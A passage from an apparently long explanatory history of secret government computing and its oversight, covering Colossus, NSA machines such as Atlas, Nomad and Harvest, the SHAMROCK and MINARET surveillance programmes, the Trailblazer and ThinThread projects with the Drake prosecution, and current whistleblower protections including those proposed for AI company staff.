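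People leaving Bletchley Park also took their know-how with them. Newman brought what he had learned to the University of Manchester, along with components from the dismantled machines. In June 1948 his laboratory became the first to run a program on an electronic computer that stored its instructions in memory. Turing had seen from Colossus that large electronic machines were practical, and in 1945 he designed a computer for the National Physical Laboratory. His design became the basis of the DEUCE, a successful early British commercial model. Flowers agreed to build Turing's machine, but the obstacle was a backlog of telephone repairs and construction that overwhelmed Dollis Hill, not secrecy. Flowers himself wanted to build an electronic telephone exchange, and he later helped to do so.

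This informal spread of knowledge helped only laboratories that employed someone from the programme, and even those employees could not cite Colossus as proof that thousands of valves would work together. Other British engineers had to rely on evidence from America. The secrecy probably caused some delay and duplicated effort, though nobody has measured how much.

### Oversight by ministers

Officials, military chiefs and Churchill's office gave the wartime approvals that Haigh and Priestley cite. Churchill and his ministers answered to Parliament in general, but Parliament could not question them about Colossus because it did not know the machine existed. In the United States, at least seven members of Congress knew what the Manhattan Project was for.

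After the war, GCHQ worked under the authority of ministers, without a statute setting out its functions, until the Intelligence Services Act 1994, fifty years after Colossus did its first job. The Act also created the Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, to examine the spending, administration and policy of GCHQ and the other intelligence agencies. The prime minister appointed its members and received its reports. The last two Colossi had by then been out of use for more than thirty years, so there was no such committee to ask whose messages they were helping to read while they were running.

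## The National Security Agency's computers and the inquiries of 1975

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government, breaks codes and protects the government's own messages. It now also helps test AI models. President Truman created it in 1952 to replace a joint military agency that had taken over much of the Army's and Navy's codebreaking in 1949. During the Second World War both services had built machines to attack particular ciphers, and from 1946 they wanted general-purpose computers. The Americans let private firms sell close copies of some of their machines but kept the originals' purpose secret, whereas Britain kept even the Colossus hardware secret for thirty years.

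### How the codebreakers bought computers

In the summer of 1946 the Navy sent James Pendergrass, a young mathematician, to a series of lectures on computers at the University of Pennsylvania, where engineers had recently finished ENIAC. He returned convinced that one computer could do the work of almost all the Navy's codebreaking machines, and wrote sample programs to prove it. Howard Campaigne, who worked with him, recalled in *Growing Up With Computers at NSA* (Eachus, Hagedorn and colleagues) that the idea seemed like heresy at the time. But special-purpose machines were slow to build, and sometimes the problem had disappeared before the machine was ready.

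The Navy then needed a company to build its machines. Samuel Snyder's *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry* (1977) explains that several companies refused such work after the war because their staff would have needed clearances, their buildings would have needed guards, and they did not expect to profit from machines with so few uses. A group of naval officers who knew the problem started a company, Engineering Research Associates, to do the work. The Navy gave it a blanket contract, under which officials could assign numbered "tasks" at short notice as long as there was money. Snyder, who worked for the agency and its predecessors from 1936 to 1964, credits strict Navy inspection for the firm's record of delivering machines that worked.

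Task 13 was a computer called Atlas, which the firm delivered in December 1950. *History of NSA General-Purpose Electronic Digital Computers* (Snyder, 1964) puts its cost at about $950,000, which was triple the original estimate according to NSA's *Before Super-Computers*. Atlas had 2,700 vacuum tubes and kept its data on a spinning magnetic drum. A program might wait 8,500 microseconds, on average, for the right part of the drum to come round, but programmers could cut this to 32 microseconds by placing their data carefully. Atlas's first working program is thought to have attacked wartime Soviet spy messages, from the same body of cables that had exposed Klaus Fuchs.

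The Army built its own computer, Abner, for about $600,000 and had it fully working in April 1952. Abner was less reliable than Atlas but better suited to codebreaking. One instruction, nicknamed "Swish", ran two streams of characters past each other, compared them in groups, counted the matches and stored the total. It could also put one stream back in memory, shifted by up to eight places, for another comparison. Colossus had also counted matches, but engineers had wired it for one cipher, whereas Abner's programmers could apply Swish to any text.

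The firms soon sold versions of these machines to other customers. Engineering Research Associates sold Atlas as the 1101 and its successor, Atlas II, as the 1103, which was more successful. In 1955 the agency hired Philco to build Solo, which Snyder believes was the first computer to use transistors throughout. The agency's director had wanted forty, but Solo arrived late and over budget and took about a year to debug, so the agency had only one built. Philco still marketed a commercial version.

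A web page from NSA's museum calls the agency a "silent partner" of the computer industry. Nearly all the evidence for its influence comes from its own staff, who had reason to be proud, and some of their claims to have been first are hard to test. But the resemblance between the commercial models and the secret ones is documented. The influence did not last. A retired senior officer, quoted in another writer's introduction to Burke's *It Wasn't All Magic*, a history of early machine codebreaking, thought that the agency drove the industry in the early days, kept pace in the 1960s and was falling behind by the 1970s.

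### Nomad

In the mid-1950s, listening posts around the world were sending the agency 37 tons of intercepted material a month, according to an NSA history. Officials had foreseen the problem and in 1950 approved Nomad, a machine for sorting huge volumes of data on magnetic tape. Raytheon won the contract in September 1951. It seemed to understand the problem best, though it was not the lowest bidder. The government agreed to pay Raytheon's costs plus a fixed fee, so it would bear any overrun.

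Raytheon started building while its engineers were still debating what kind of memory to use, how instructions should refer to data and which type of circuit would be most reliable. They also planned elaborate circuits to catch errors, but the agency had most of these removed to save money.

The tape system was the hardest part. The tape was three inches wide, carried 36 channels of information, and stopped and started 100 times a second. Snyder says that a running drive sounded like a machine gun, and the engineers had to build a soundproof housing around it. They completed only three test models.

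A leading expert on the tapes resigned early in 1953. Secrecy made things worse, because the project manager later failed to get full clearance and the agency had trouble explaining to him why it needed some of the features he was building. In 1954 a review recommended ending the Nomad contract because of the delays and extra costs, and because the machine would probably be out of date when it arrived. The agency cancelled the contract in June, after spending about $3.25 million.

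Snyder wrote that the agency was partly at fault, although it would be more comforting to blame Raytheon. It had awarded the contract before doing enough work on the design, had not looked closely enough at whether the bidders could do the job, and had too few technical staff to supervise the winner. *Before Super-Computers* likewise blames shifting requirements and inadequate monitoring. Hogan (1986) summed up the result as "too little, too late, and for too much money" in *General and Special-Purpose Computers*, an internal study of lessons from the agency's machines.

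Some of the spending on Nomad proved useful. Raytheon reused the basic design in a commercial proposal that led to Honeywell's first large computer, and several of its engineers left to found a company that sold standard circuit cards. The public did not learn Nomad's exact cost for half a century, until the agency released Snyder's history in 2004. When the agency released *Before Super-Computers* five years later, a censor blacked out the cost, although it was already public.

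### Harvest

In May 1955, less than a year after the agency cancelled Nomad, IBM brought it plans for a very fast computer called Stretch. IBM had spent millions on the research and was short of money to build the machine. It offered the agency the first one for a fixed price of $3.5 million. IBM also offered Stretch to the Atomic Energy Commission, and later built it for the commission's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

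The agency's engineers thought this a great bargain but turned it down, because they doubted that the memory was ready and the design suited scientific arithmetic better than codebreaking. Instead, the agency paid IBM to study the doubtful parts first. It spent $821,203 on fast memory, $828,340 on a design for its own needs and, from 1957, $337,443 on a better tape system. It also sent a team to explain its problems to IBM employees cleared to hear them.

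IBM submitted a design in May 1957. A group of 14 programmers and three engineers then estimated how long the machine would take on 15 typical problems. They expected it to be 100 to 200 times as fast as existing equipment in most cases, and 50 to 100 times as fast where sorting took up most of the time. The agency ordered the machine, Harvest, in April 1958.

Harvest was a Stretch computer with an extra unit for processing long streams of characters. Its six large memories together held 98,304 64-bit words, and it also had two small, faster memories. The streaming unit took in two streams at once, compared or combined them, and sent out a third. Checkpoints detected chosen characters and could substitute others without slowing the stream. The unit could also count events and switch operations when a count reached a set level.

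Harvest's most powerful feature was automatic table look-up. A codebreaker might want to find every three-letter group in a long text that appears on a list. Comparing each group with every entry would be slow. A computer can instead number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and turn each group into a memory address, so that CAT becomes 2 × 1,024 + 0 × 32 + 19, or 2,067. The program stores a 1 at that address if CAT is on the list and a 0 if it is not. It then needs to check only one place in memory for each group it reads, however long the list is. Programmers already used this method on ordinary computers, but Harvest had circuits that worked out the address and looked it up as the text passed through.

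The tape system, Tractor, could find a cartridge on a shelf, load it and start reading without human help. It held up to 480 cartridges with about 44 billion characters in all, and each drive could read 1,128,000 characters a second.

Snyder compared the finished machine with the plan:

| | Planned | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a word in fast memory | 0.5 microseconds | 0.9 microseconds |
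| Time to reach a word in large memory | 2 microseconds | 2.18 microseconds |
| Time for each character in a stream | 0.2 microseconds | 0.3 microseconds |
| Tape cartridges at each handler | 80 | 160 |
| Delivery | about October 1960 | January 1962 |
| Cost | original estimate | about 32% more |

Harvest could process a character in 0.3 microseconds, or more than three million characters a second, over 600 times the rate at which the first Colossus read its tape. Snyder itemised the studies and put the software contract at $2,189,000, but gave no total price for the machine. The estimates of a hundredfold gain date from before IBM built the machine, so they are not test results.

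Harvest ran from 1962 to 1976. Snyder wrote that it ran very well throughout and did jobs that no other computer could have done. *Before Super-Computers* is more critical, describing Harvest as hard to use, slower than planned and never able to run several programs at once, which its designers had hoped it would do. By the time the agency retired it, large commercial computers were faster and more reliable. Harvest was still a success, because it worked, met a need and lasted fourteen years.

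Harvest probably succeeded where Nomad failed mainly because the agency paid about $2 million to resolve technical questions before building the machine. It had signed the contract to build Nomad while the tape system and memory were still unsettled. When one kind of fast memory for Harvest fell behind in 1960, the builders used a slower one instead of delaying the whole machine. IBM had also put its own money into the research, and the agency had learned to keep more of its own people close to the contractor.

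### Project Lightning

Project Lightning was a five-year, $25 million research programme into faster electronic parts, separate from Harvest. Popular accounts often confuse the two. ClearanceJobs, for example, describes Lightning as a plan to build a machine "dubbed Harvest, for $25 million".

According to a story that Snyder repeats, Lightning began at a cocktail party in July 1956. General Ralph Canine, the agency's first director, was tired of hearing that computers could not keep up with the work, and demanded a machine a thousand times as fast as existing ones. "I'll get the money!" he said. His engineers soon turned this demand into research on faster switches, memories and circuits. Wigington, one of the agency's engineers, complained in an internal review, *The LIGHTNING Program*, that the phrase "the LIGHTNING machine" had become "a major annoyance", because the programme was never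 meant to end in a single computer. IBM worked on both Lightning and Harvest, which may help to explain the confusion. One component did link the two projects, a fast diode that Sperry Rand developed under Lightning and that went into Harvest's memory.

Lightning was unusually open for work funded by a codebreaking agency. Its contractors published more than 160 articles and applied for 320 patents, and the research produced 71 university theses. Many of the devices its researchers favoured were dead ends. Superconducting switches did not become as fast as researchers had hoped, and ordinary transistors overtook the tunnel diode, another fast switch. Hogan still counts the programme as a success, because it pushed companies towards faster circuits and produced the instruments needed to measure them.

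Two years after Nomad, the agency again planned a large contract programme with few technical people to supervise it. Wigington wrote that only a handful of its staff were ever directly involved, some of them part time. He thought this was right for the first phase, when the contractors needed freedom to think, but that closer direction in the second phase would have achieved more.

### Who approved the machines

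The agency's managers approved Nomad and later cancelled it. Its second director, General John Samford, approved Harvest over the objections of Snyder and of Howard Engstrom, the deputy director, who thought that the technology was not ready and that Harvest would take money from other research. Lightning went to officials above the agency. The Deputy Secretary of Defense approved it in October 1956, the presidential adviser James Killian endorsed it at a White House conference that December, and Eisenhower personally backed it. People still remembered Nomad's failure, and *Before Super-Computers* says that such failures made the President's scientific advisers reluctant to fund work inside the agency.

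These histories name no member of Congress among the people who approved the three projects. Congress voted the defence budgets that paid for the agency, and a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees dealt with intelligence spending in private. It is unclear whether they heard about any of these machines by name. Congress knew that the agency existed, and in 1959 it passed a law allowing the agency to withhold facts about its organisation, staff and activities. Censors were still citing that law in 2010, when they removed large parts of Hogan's study before releasing it.

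The executive branch looked much more closely. Hatch, in *DDE & NSA*, describes three reviews in the 1950s:

- A commission under the former president Herbert Hoover reported in 1955 that the agency was efficient, and wanted spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project "at once". The Defense Department replied that the agency was short of qualified people, not money.
- A panel under Killian studied the danger of a surprise Soviet attack and called for better intelligence.
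- William Baker of Bell Telephone Laboratories led a group of scientists who studied the agency's codebreaking. He told Eisenhower in February 1958 that code makers had got ahead of codebreakers, but that the agency "has paid its way".

Some cabinet members worried about the cost of American communications intelligence, which one estimate put at about $500 million a year. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey said he was "numb" at the rate of increase. When the Defense Secretary questioned whether the results were worth the money, Eisenhower sided with the agency.

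According to Hatch, the reviewers asked whether the agency was skilful, was worth the money and kept its secrets. But throughout all three reviews, the agency was receiving copies of telegrams that Americans had sent abroad.

### Telegrams and watch lists

Operation SHAMROCK began in August 1945, when the Army asked the three main international telegraph companies, RCA, ITT and Western Union, to keep supplying copies of messages as they had during wartime censorship. The companies' lawyers doubted that this was legal in peacetime, because a 1934 law restricted the disclosure of private communications. In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured executives that the Truman administration would protect them, but said he could not bind his successors. His successor, Louis Johnson, repeated the assurance in 1949 and said that Truman and the Attorney General had approved. The programme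 ran until 1975, but the Senate committee that investigated it found no sign that the companies received any such assurance after 1949.

At first the companies supplied paper copies, microfilm or punched tape, and staff sorted the messages by hand, looking mainly for those involving foreign targets. In the early 1960s RCA and ITT began storing telegrams on magnetic tape, and the agency received the tapes. A computer could then search every message for a name, address or phrase, so it could find telegrams that merely mentioned someone. Searching for these by hand would have been too slow to be practical.

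Truman's officials had approved SHAMROCK's copying of telegrams when people could read only a small part of them. The companies later began storing their messages on tape for their own reasons, and the old approval then covered a search of everything on the tapes without the need for a new order.

Harvest was running in those years and could search text quickly, so it may have been used on the telegrams, but this is a guess. The released version of *Before Super-Computers* covers Harvest's whole working life and does not mention them. The agency had more than 100 computers by 1968, so another machine may have done the job.

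The names to search for came from watch lists. In the early 1960s these included Americans who travelled to Cuba. In 1967 the Army asked for information on foreign influence over unrest in American cities and protests against the Vietnam War, and other departments added names of their own. The agency gave this work the code name MINARET in 1969. Its rules required that reports on Americans not show that they came from the agency. Staff searched telegrams and other international communications, including some telephone calls.

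General Lew Allen, who became director in 1973, later gave the totals. Between 1967 and 1973, the lists for terrorism, threats to the President and foreign influence included about 1,200 American names, and a separate list for drug trafficking included about 450. At the peak, about 800 names were listed at once. The agency issued around 3,900 reports. SHAMROCK affected far more people, but nobody can say how many. The agency estimated that in SHAMROCK's last two or three years, analysts looked at about 150,000 telegrams a month, which computers had selected from a much larger number.

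The FBI, the CIA, the Secret Service, the Army and the federal drug agency all supplied names for MINARET, and no court approved any of them. In January 1971 the NSA's director, Admiral Noel Gayler, described the arrangement in a memorandum to the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General, who let it continue. Thomas Johnson's internal history of the agency calls the operation "disreputable if not outright illegal" and lists some of its targets, including Martin Luther King, the boxer Muhammad Ali, the columnist Art Buchwald and two serving senators, Frank Church and Howard Baker. The government did not release those names until 2013.

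### What the Church Committee found

In January 1975, a month after the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the war, the Senate set up a committee to investigate the intelligence agencies. Neither Frank Church, its chairman, nor Baker, a member, seems to have known that his own name had been on a watch list.

The committee's staff at first had little idea what to ask the agency. Their best lead came from papers in which the CIA had listed its own questionable activities. The entries included office space in New York that the CIA had provided so that the agency could copy telegrams, and a request to monitor Americans in the antiwar movement. Newspapers then published parts of the story, and Louis Tordella, the agency's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, explained SHAMROCK to the staff. He said that only one manager, apart from himself and the directors,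 had been responsible for it, and that as far as he knew, no president since Truman had been told.

Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, while the investigation was under way. MINARET had already stopped in 1973. The Supreme Court had ruled the year before that the government needed a warrant to wiretap purely domestic groups in the name of national security, and Attorney General Elliot Richardson wrote to Allen telling him to stop supplying the FBI and Secret Service with information from the lists. Earlier attorneys general also had the legal authority to stop MINARET by letter.

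On 29 October 1975 Allen became the first director of the agency to testify in public about its work. He argued that the agency had collected foreign intelligence, which was its job, and that other departments had chosen the names. Every message had at least one end outside the United States, and in more than 90% of cases at least one party was foreign. He said the lists had helped prevent a major terrorist act and stop large drug shipments.

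This defence was partly reasonable. The 1972 ruling had left open whether the President needed a warrant to gather foreign intelligence, and a government may well want to know whom a suspected terrorist is telephoning. But the defence works much better for terrorists and drug traffickers than for a civil rights leader or a newspaper humorist. It also depends on the departments having had good reasons for the names they supplied, which the agency was poorly placed to check. Senator Walter Mondale asked the deputy director, Benson Buffham, whether officials who discussed plans for wider surveillance in 1970 had worried about whether it was legal. Buffham replied that this "didn't enter into the discussions".

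The Ford administration did not want the committee to publish anything about SHAMROCK. The committee voted to publish anyway, and on 6 November Church read out an account that named the companies. The committee's final report, in 1976, called SHAMROCK "probably the largest governmental interception program affecting Americans ever undertaken". By then the government had already started and ended both programmes, so the public could argue only about the rules for the future.

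### Supervising a purchase and supervising its use

Nomad's supervisors could tell that it was failing because Raytheon was not meeting the specification, the price or the delivery date. The supervision was late and thin, as Snyder admitted, but it was enough for the agency to cancel the contract and buy the next machine more carefully. A congressional auditor with the right clearance could probably have seen sooner that the project was failing.

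None of those measures would have revealed a problem with SHAMROCK. It did not depend on a large contract, and it delivered the telegrams as intended. The tapes became more useful as the computers improved. The experts who tested the design of Harvest on 15 typical problems wanted to know how fast it would run, which did not depend on whether it was searching for the name of a Soviet official or an American senator.

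An outsider supervising the use of such a machine has to know whose messages go into it, what names it searches for, who asked for them, and what happens to the results. The outsider also has to keep checking, because an agency buys a large computer only once every few years, but staff can add a name to a list in minutes and at no cost. Campaigne, who had managed Lightning, told the panel of veterans that computers had seldom allowed the agency to manage with fewer people, because it had used them to take on more kinds of work.

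Secrecy made both kinds of supervision harder, especially supervision of use. Technical staff at the agency and at IBM had to understand Harvest in order to build it, so informed people could always object to the design, as Engstrom and Snyder did. Very few people needed to know the whole of SHAMROCK. The companies knew what they handed over but not what the agency did with it, and the departments that received reports did not need to know how the agency had obtained the messages.

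### The committees and the law of 1978

President Ford issued an executive order in February 1976 that restricted the agency's interception of Americans' communications. But a later president could change the order without Congress's approval, and the investigators wanted more permanent restrictions.

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in July 1977. The new committees could examine the agencies' budgets and ask how they used the money. Their members had clearances and specialist staff, which the House leaders of 1944 had lacked when Stimson briefed them on the bomb. Other members of Congress still had to rely on the committees, as they had relied on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

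The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which President Carter signed on 25 October 1978, set up a special court that met in secret. Before targeting the communications of a particular American inside the United States for foreign intelligence, the government now generally had to show one of the court's judges probable cause to believe the person was an agent of a foreign power. It also had to limit what it kept and shared about other Americans whose messages it incidentally collected. The Attorney General had to report to the two intelligence committees every six months.

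A watch list like MINARET's would have been much harder to run under this law. To monitor Art Buchwald, who was on MINARET's list, the government would have had to explain to a judge why he was an agent of a foreign power. The requirement applied to each target, however little the search cost, so oversight did not depend on someone noticing a large item in a budget.

The law left most interception outside the United States to the executive branch, and until 2008 it did not require a court order to target Americans abroad. The judges heard only from the government, because the person under surveillance could not know about the case. Both the court and the committees depended on officials for the facts. If officials decided that a programme did not need a court order, or told only a few members of Congress about it, the court and committees could be as badly informed as Congress had been about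 SHAMROCK.

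## Trailblazer and ThinThread: a failed secret programme and its whistleblowers

In the 1950s the National Security Agency commissioned Nomad and Harvest because it was collecting more than its staff could read. By the late 1990s it had the same problem on a larger scale. Email, mobile phones and the internet had multiplied the traffic, and most of it was useless to an intelligence agency. A Baltimore Sun article quoted in OODA Loop's *Siobhan Gorman blazes a trail through Ft. Meade* said the agency took in 2 million "bits of data" an hour. This presumably meant separate items, since two million binary digits is only 250 kilobytes. According to a congressional inquiry cited by the Center for Public Integrity, the agency apparently held relevant messages before the attacks of 11 September 2001 but did not process them until afterwards.

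The agency was developing two systems that might have helped. A small team of its own staff built ThinThread, and contractors were to build the much larger Trailblazer. The agency chose Trailblazer, spent six years on it and then cancelled it. The public knows about the failure mainly because insiders complained to a congressional committee, an inspector general and eventually a newspaper.

### How the two systems worked

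William Binney, a mathematician who had spent about thirty years at the agency, was one of ThinThread's designers. According to *The Secret Sharer* (Mayer, 2011), Binney wanted to link information from financial transactions, travel records, web searches and GPS equipment. By 2000 he had a network that could chart relationships between people in real time. The agency normally sent what it collected to headquarters for analysis, but ThinThread sorted data at the point of collection and discarded what was useless, so headquarters had far less to store and search.

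ThinThread also automatically encrypted data about Americans, according to emptywheel's *Thomas Drake*, a commentary on the later prosecution. The portrait series Americans Who Tell the Truth adds that the source stayed encrypted until a warrant was approved.

If a suspect in Karachi often telephoned a number in Hamburg, and someone at that number then called Ohio, a system of this kind could keep the record of the three linked phones and drop thousands of unrelated calls. An analyst would see a code in place of the Ohio subscriber's name. If the pattern looked suspicious, the agency could ask a judge for a warrant, and would learn the name only if the judge agreed. Under MINARET, by contrast, staff had started with the names of Americans and searched for their messages.

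Trailblazer had the much broader purpose of giving the whole agency common standards and a shared framework for work on digital networks. The best source on the programme is the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), a Top Secret audit that the government later released with most of the text blacked out. Contractors were to assemble the system largely from commercial technology in "spiral developments", building and testing a first version, then adding to it in later rounds. General Michael Hayden, the agency's director, signed the programme's charter on 24 March 2000. The charter also made the programme responsible for changing the agency's working practices and culture, an ambitious goal for a computer system and one that makes success hard to measure.

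### Six years and $1.2 billion

Trailblazer began in 1999 according to the Baltimore Sun, and in the 2000 fiscal year according to the auditors. Both may be right, because that fiscal year began in October 1999. Government Executive's *The Success of Failure* (2007) reports that managers knew in 1999 that the system was not working as designed. That seems too early, because Hayden had not yet signed the programme's charter. More plausibly, it reports that over the following years the agency moved Trailblazer from one management team to another, and that the teams made the design more complicated.

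In October 2002 the agency awarded the main contract, worth $280 million, to a group of companies led by Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC). The group was to build a "technology demonstration platform", a working version to test the main ideas. William Black, the agency's deputy director, oversaw the programme. He had left the agency to work for SAIC and returned in 2000. *Contractor has close ties with staff of NSA* (Gorman, 2006) reported that intelligence experts blamed both the agency and the company for the lack of progress.

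The agency's own inspector general also criticised how it managed contractors. According to IRE, an association of investigative journalists, his report, which it dates to 2003, described "inadequate management and oversight" and overpayment. The Pentagon's auditors list a report of September 2004 that criticised improper cost increases and excessive labour rates. This is probably the same report, since the auditors knew of only one on Trailblazer from his office in five years. The agency had also supervised a contractor badly on Nomad, half a century earlier.

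In 2005 Hayden told a Senate hearing that Trailblazer was several hundred million dollars over budget and years behind schedule. The agency had planned to decide in December 2004 whether the platform was ready for the next stage of development. Technical problems delayed the decision to February 2005, and an advisory panel then recommended resetting the whole plan, which moved the decision to late that summer. The agency cancelled Trailblazer in 2006, according to Type Investigations (2013).

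Trailblazer's cost is usually given as $1.2 billion. Gorman (2006), in *System error*, attributed that figure to current and former officials. Government Executive and the Center for Public Integrity both drew on her newspaper's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it. The auditors' figures might settle the matter, but censors removed them. Type Investigations writes of a "multibillion-dollar contract", which greatly overstates the main contract.

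The Baltimore Sun's *Report criticizes project's oversight* acknowledged that Trailblazer had produced a few tools, and the agency told the auditors that the programme had already delivered significant capabilities. By then, the agency did not expect the full system to begin working until the 2009 fiscal year, so it was unfinished in 2006 partly because it was not yet due. But given Hayden's own testimony, it is hard to argue that the programme was going well.

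### The House committee

Diane Roark, a Republican staff member, oversaw the agency for the House intelligence committee. Early in the programme, several agency employees told her they objected to Trailblazer. Hayden then sent his staff a memo complaining that individuals in a session with the agency's congressional overseers had taken a position "in direct opposition" to the agency's decision. He wrote of such actions, "I cannot tolerate them." A director needs staff to carry out decisions they dislike, but a committee that hears only the director's view learns little about whether those decisions are sound.

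For a second opinion, the committee ordered a study by the National Center for Applied Technology, whose reviewers examined the programme office's work and interviewed key staff. In July 2001 they reported that Trailblazer was poorly executed and criticised part of it as overly expensive, but a censor removed the words identifying which part. The same team took another quick look in December. It found some promising changes in management and listed the remaining problems, which are also blacked out. In the defence authorisation for 2002, Congress said that the agency had made "only modest progress" in the area most important to its future.

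Unlike the congressional leaders of 1944, the House committee had its own expert advice. The warning came fifteen months before the agency signed the main contract, and Congress could have withheld the money. But after the attacks of September 2001, few members would have wanted to cut the agency's largest modernisation programme. Roark took her concerns to Porter Goss, the committee's chairman, who rebuffed her.

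### The inspector general's audit

In September 2002 Roark and three former agency employees, Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general. Thomas Drake, a senior executive still at the agency who preferred ThinThread, gave the auditors information. The auditors worked from April 2003 to May 2004 and issued their report on 15 December 2004.

The complaint made four specific allegations, three of which are at least partly readable in the released text: that Trailblazer had wasted a large sum, that the agency had "disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs", and that it had modified or suppressed studies. The second is an allegation, though later accounts often quote it as the auditors' conclusion. When the agency objected to the word "wasted", the auditors replied that they were only describing the complaint.

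The auditors supported the complainants more clearly elsewhere. When the agency denied having disregarded solutions, the auditors called its comments inaccurate. The agency also questioned a statement about studies, in a passage that is mostly blacked out. The auditors answered that they had documents to support the statement but had promised to keep their sources anonymous. Many of the agency and contractor staff they interviewed had asked for anonymity because they feared "management reprisal".

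Hayden disagreed strongly with the findings. He said the world's most advanced cryptologic experts had assessed the situation and were confident in what the agency had done. The agency maintained that the auditors had produced no evidence to support the complaint. According to the covering memo, it rejected two of their six recommendations and accepted the others in part. It agreed to set up an independent team to review part of the programme and give the results to the official who would decide on the next stage. In February 2005 it expected the team to report by the end of May.

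The chairs and senior minority members of the intelligence, armed services and defence appropriations panels in both houses received the full audit, so it may well have hastened the cancellation. The public got only a censored copy, in June 2011, five years after Trailblazer ended. The Department of Defense Inspector General released the audit again in March 2016, two and a half years after a private researcher requested it, but it was still heavily censored. One appendix has headings for an "optimal system" and a cost analysis, but readers cannot see which system the auditors thought best or what it would have cost.

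### Would ThinThread have worked?

Hayden later said that his technical experts admired parts of ThinThread but did not think it could be scaled up to meet the agency's needs. Its supporters said that it worked and that the agency dropped it for other reasons. In a May 2006 Baltimore Sun article excerpted by EFF, a digital rights group, several intelligence officials blamed the decision on bureaucratic infighting and a sudden White House expansion of the agency's surveillance powers.

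The best public evidence is the auditors' summary of a formal test that agency staff carried out from 1 to 18 March 2002. At the time of the test, six months after the September 2001 attacks, ThinThread still had a programme team, a pilot site and plans for deployment. This complicates the common story that the agency cancelled it about three weeks before the attacks. The agency seems to have rejected ThinThread as an alternative to Trailblazer well before work on it ended.

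The testers found no technical issue that would prevent something, but a censor removed the end of the sentence. They thought the development procedures effective and said that work with the pilot site was going smoothly. They were much less happy about the arrangements for wider use:

- The team had written no user guide and no installation or maintenance manual, and had no detailed schedule.
- Users with a problem had to know someone on the team to contact. One person maintained part of the system, and the testers doubted that this person could cope with many more users.
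- The team lacked enough people with the right skills to plan and carry out installations.
- It had no clear specification and no method of validating the results, so nobody could determine whether the system had succeeded or failed.

The testers called several of these gaps a serious risk to deployment. Money and staff could have filled most of them, probably for a small fraction of what Trailblazer cost. The missing specification is a bigger problem for ThinThread's supporters, because a system that does well at one site may still fail when handling a whole agency's traffic, and the released text contains no test on that scale. The text supports the claim that ThinThread was a promising prototype and that the agency had good reason to try it more widely before committing so much to Trailblazer, but it does not establish that ThinThread would have replaced Trailblazer.

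According to the Sun, one component of ThinThread became the backbone of the agency's warrantless surveillance. If so, the agency used ThinThread technology for the kind of surveillance that Binney had designed the encryption to prevent. The readable allegations in the complaint concern money and neglected alternatives, not surveillance of Americans.

### The press and the prosecution of Thomas Drake

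In November 2005 Drake contacted Siobhan Gorman, a reporter at the Baltimore Sun. Her articles on Trailblazer began appearing in January 2006 and also drew on the agency inspector general's report, which the Sun had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. By then Congress had known about the cost and delays for some time, so the articles were probably not the main reason for the cancellation. But the public learned of the failure from them five years before the censored audit came out.

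The FBI was meanwhile looking for whoever had told the New York Times about the warrantless surveillance. Its investigation led to the people behind the 2002 complaint, though they had not been the newspaper's source. A notice in the audit promised that the Pentagon's hotline "fully protected" the identity of every caller. In July 2007, armed FBI agents searched the homes of Roark, Binney and Wiebe. Binney has said the agents pointed guns at him and his wife. The government never charged Roark, Binney, Wiebe or Loomis with a crime.

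Agents searched Drake's home that November. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, including offences under the Espionage Act of 1917, obstruction of justice and making false statements. He could have spent more than 30 years in prison. In June 2011, days before the trial, prosecutors dropped those charges and he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour involving misuse of a government computer. He did not go to prison.

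PRI (2013) described Drake's offence as sharing classified information with someone not authorised to receive it, while Emptywheel argued that the documents in the case were unclassified. Drake did pass government information to a reporter without permission, and the government had a legitimate interest in stopping employees from doing that. It may have dropped the felony charges partly because a trial would have revealed secrets, a problem that had once kept it from charging Theodore Hall. Jesselyn Radack, one of Drake's representatives, called that explanation a myth. Whatever the reason, ten felony charges were very heavy for conduct that ended in a misdemeanour, and the case gave other employees a strong reason to keep quiet.

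### Protection for whistleblowers now

Staff in classified programmes now have more legal protection than the complainants had in 2002, as long as they use approved channels. A 1998 law let intelligence employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees, but it did not forbid retaliation. President Obama banned reprisals against intelligence employees in 2012, and Congress wrote similar protections into law in 2014. These protections cover lawful reports to superiors, inspectors general and the intelligence committees, and they bar agencies from revoking a security clearance as punishment. In 2018 Congress extended the ban on reprisals to contractors' staff.

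Enforcement stays mostly inside the executive branch. Inspectors general investigate complaints of reprisal, and a panel of them can review a disputed case, but the whistleblower generally cannot sue. The laws do not protect someone who gives classified information to a reporter. They would now protect Drake's help to the auditors but not his contact with Gorman.

The main federal proposal to protect whistleblowers at AI companies is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that they would have to act in good faith but would not need to prove that anyone had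 broken the law. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it failed to act, sue in federal court for reinstatement and double back pay. Companies could not use contracts to make workers give up these rights, according to Congress.wiki, an unofficial guide to legislation.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill, and that Grassley is concerned about the alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements to silence staff. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. AIWI, an advocacy group, wants the bill to also protect people who go public when other reports have failed or the danger is imminent. Because the bill deals with discrimination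 by employers, it would not obviously help someone who, like Drake, faced prosecution for disclosing government information.

California already has a narrower law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It bars developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger. Those employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Unlike the federal bill, the law's new protection does not cover independent contractors.

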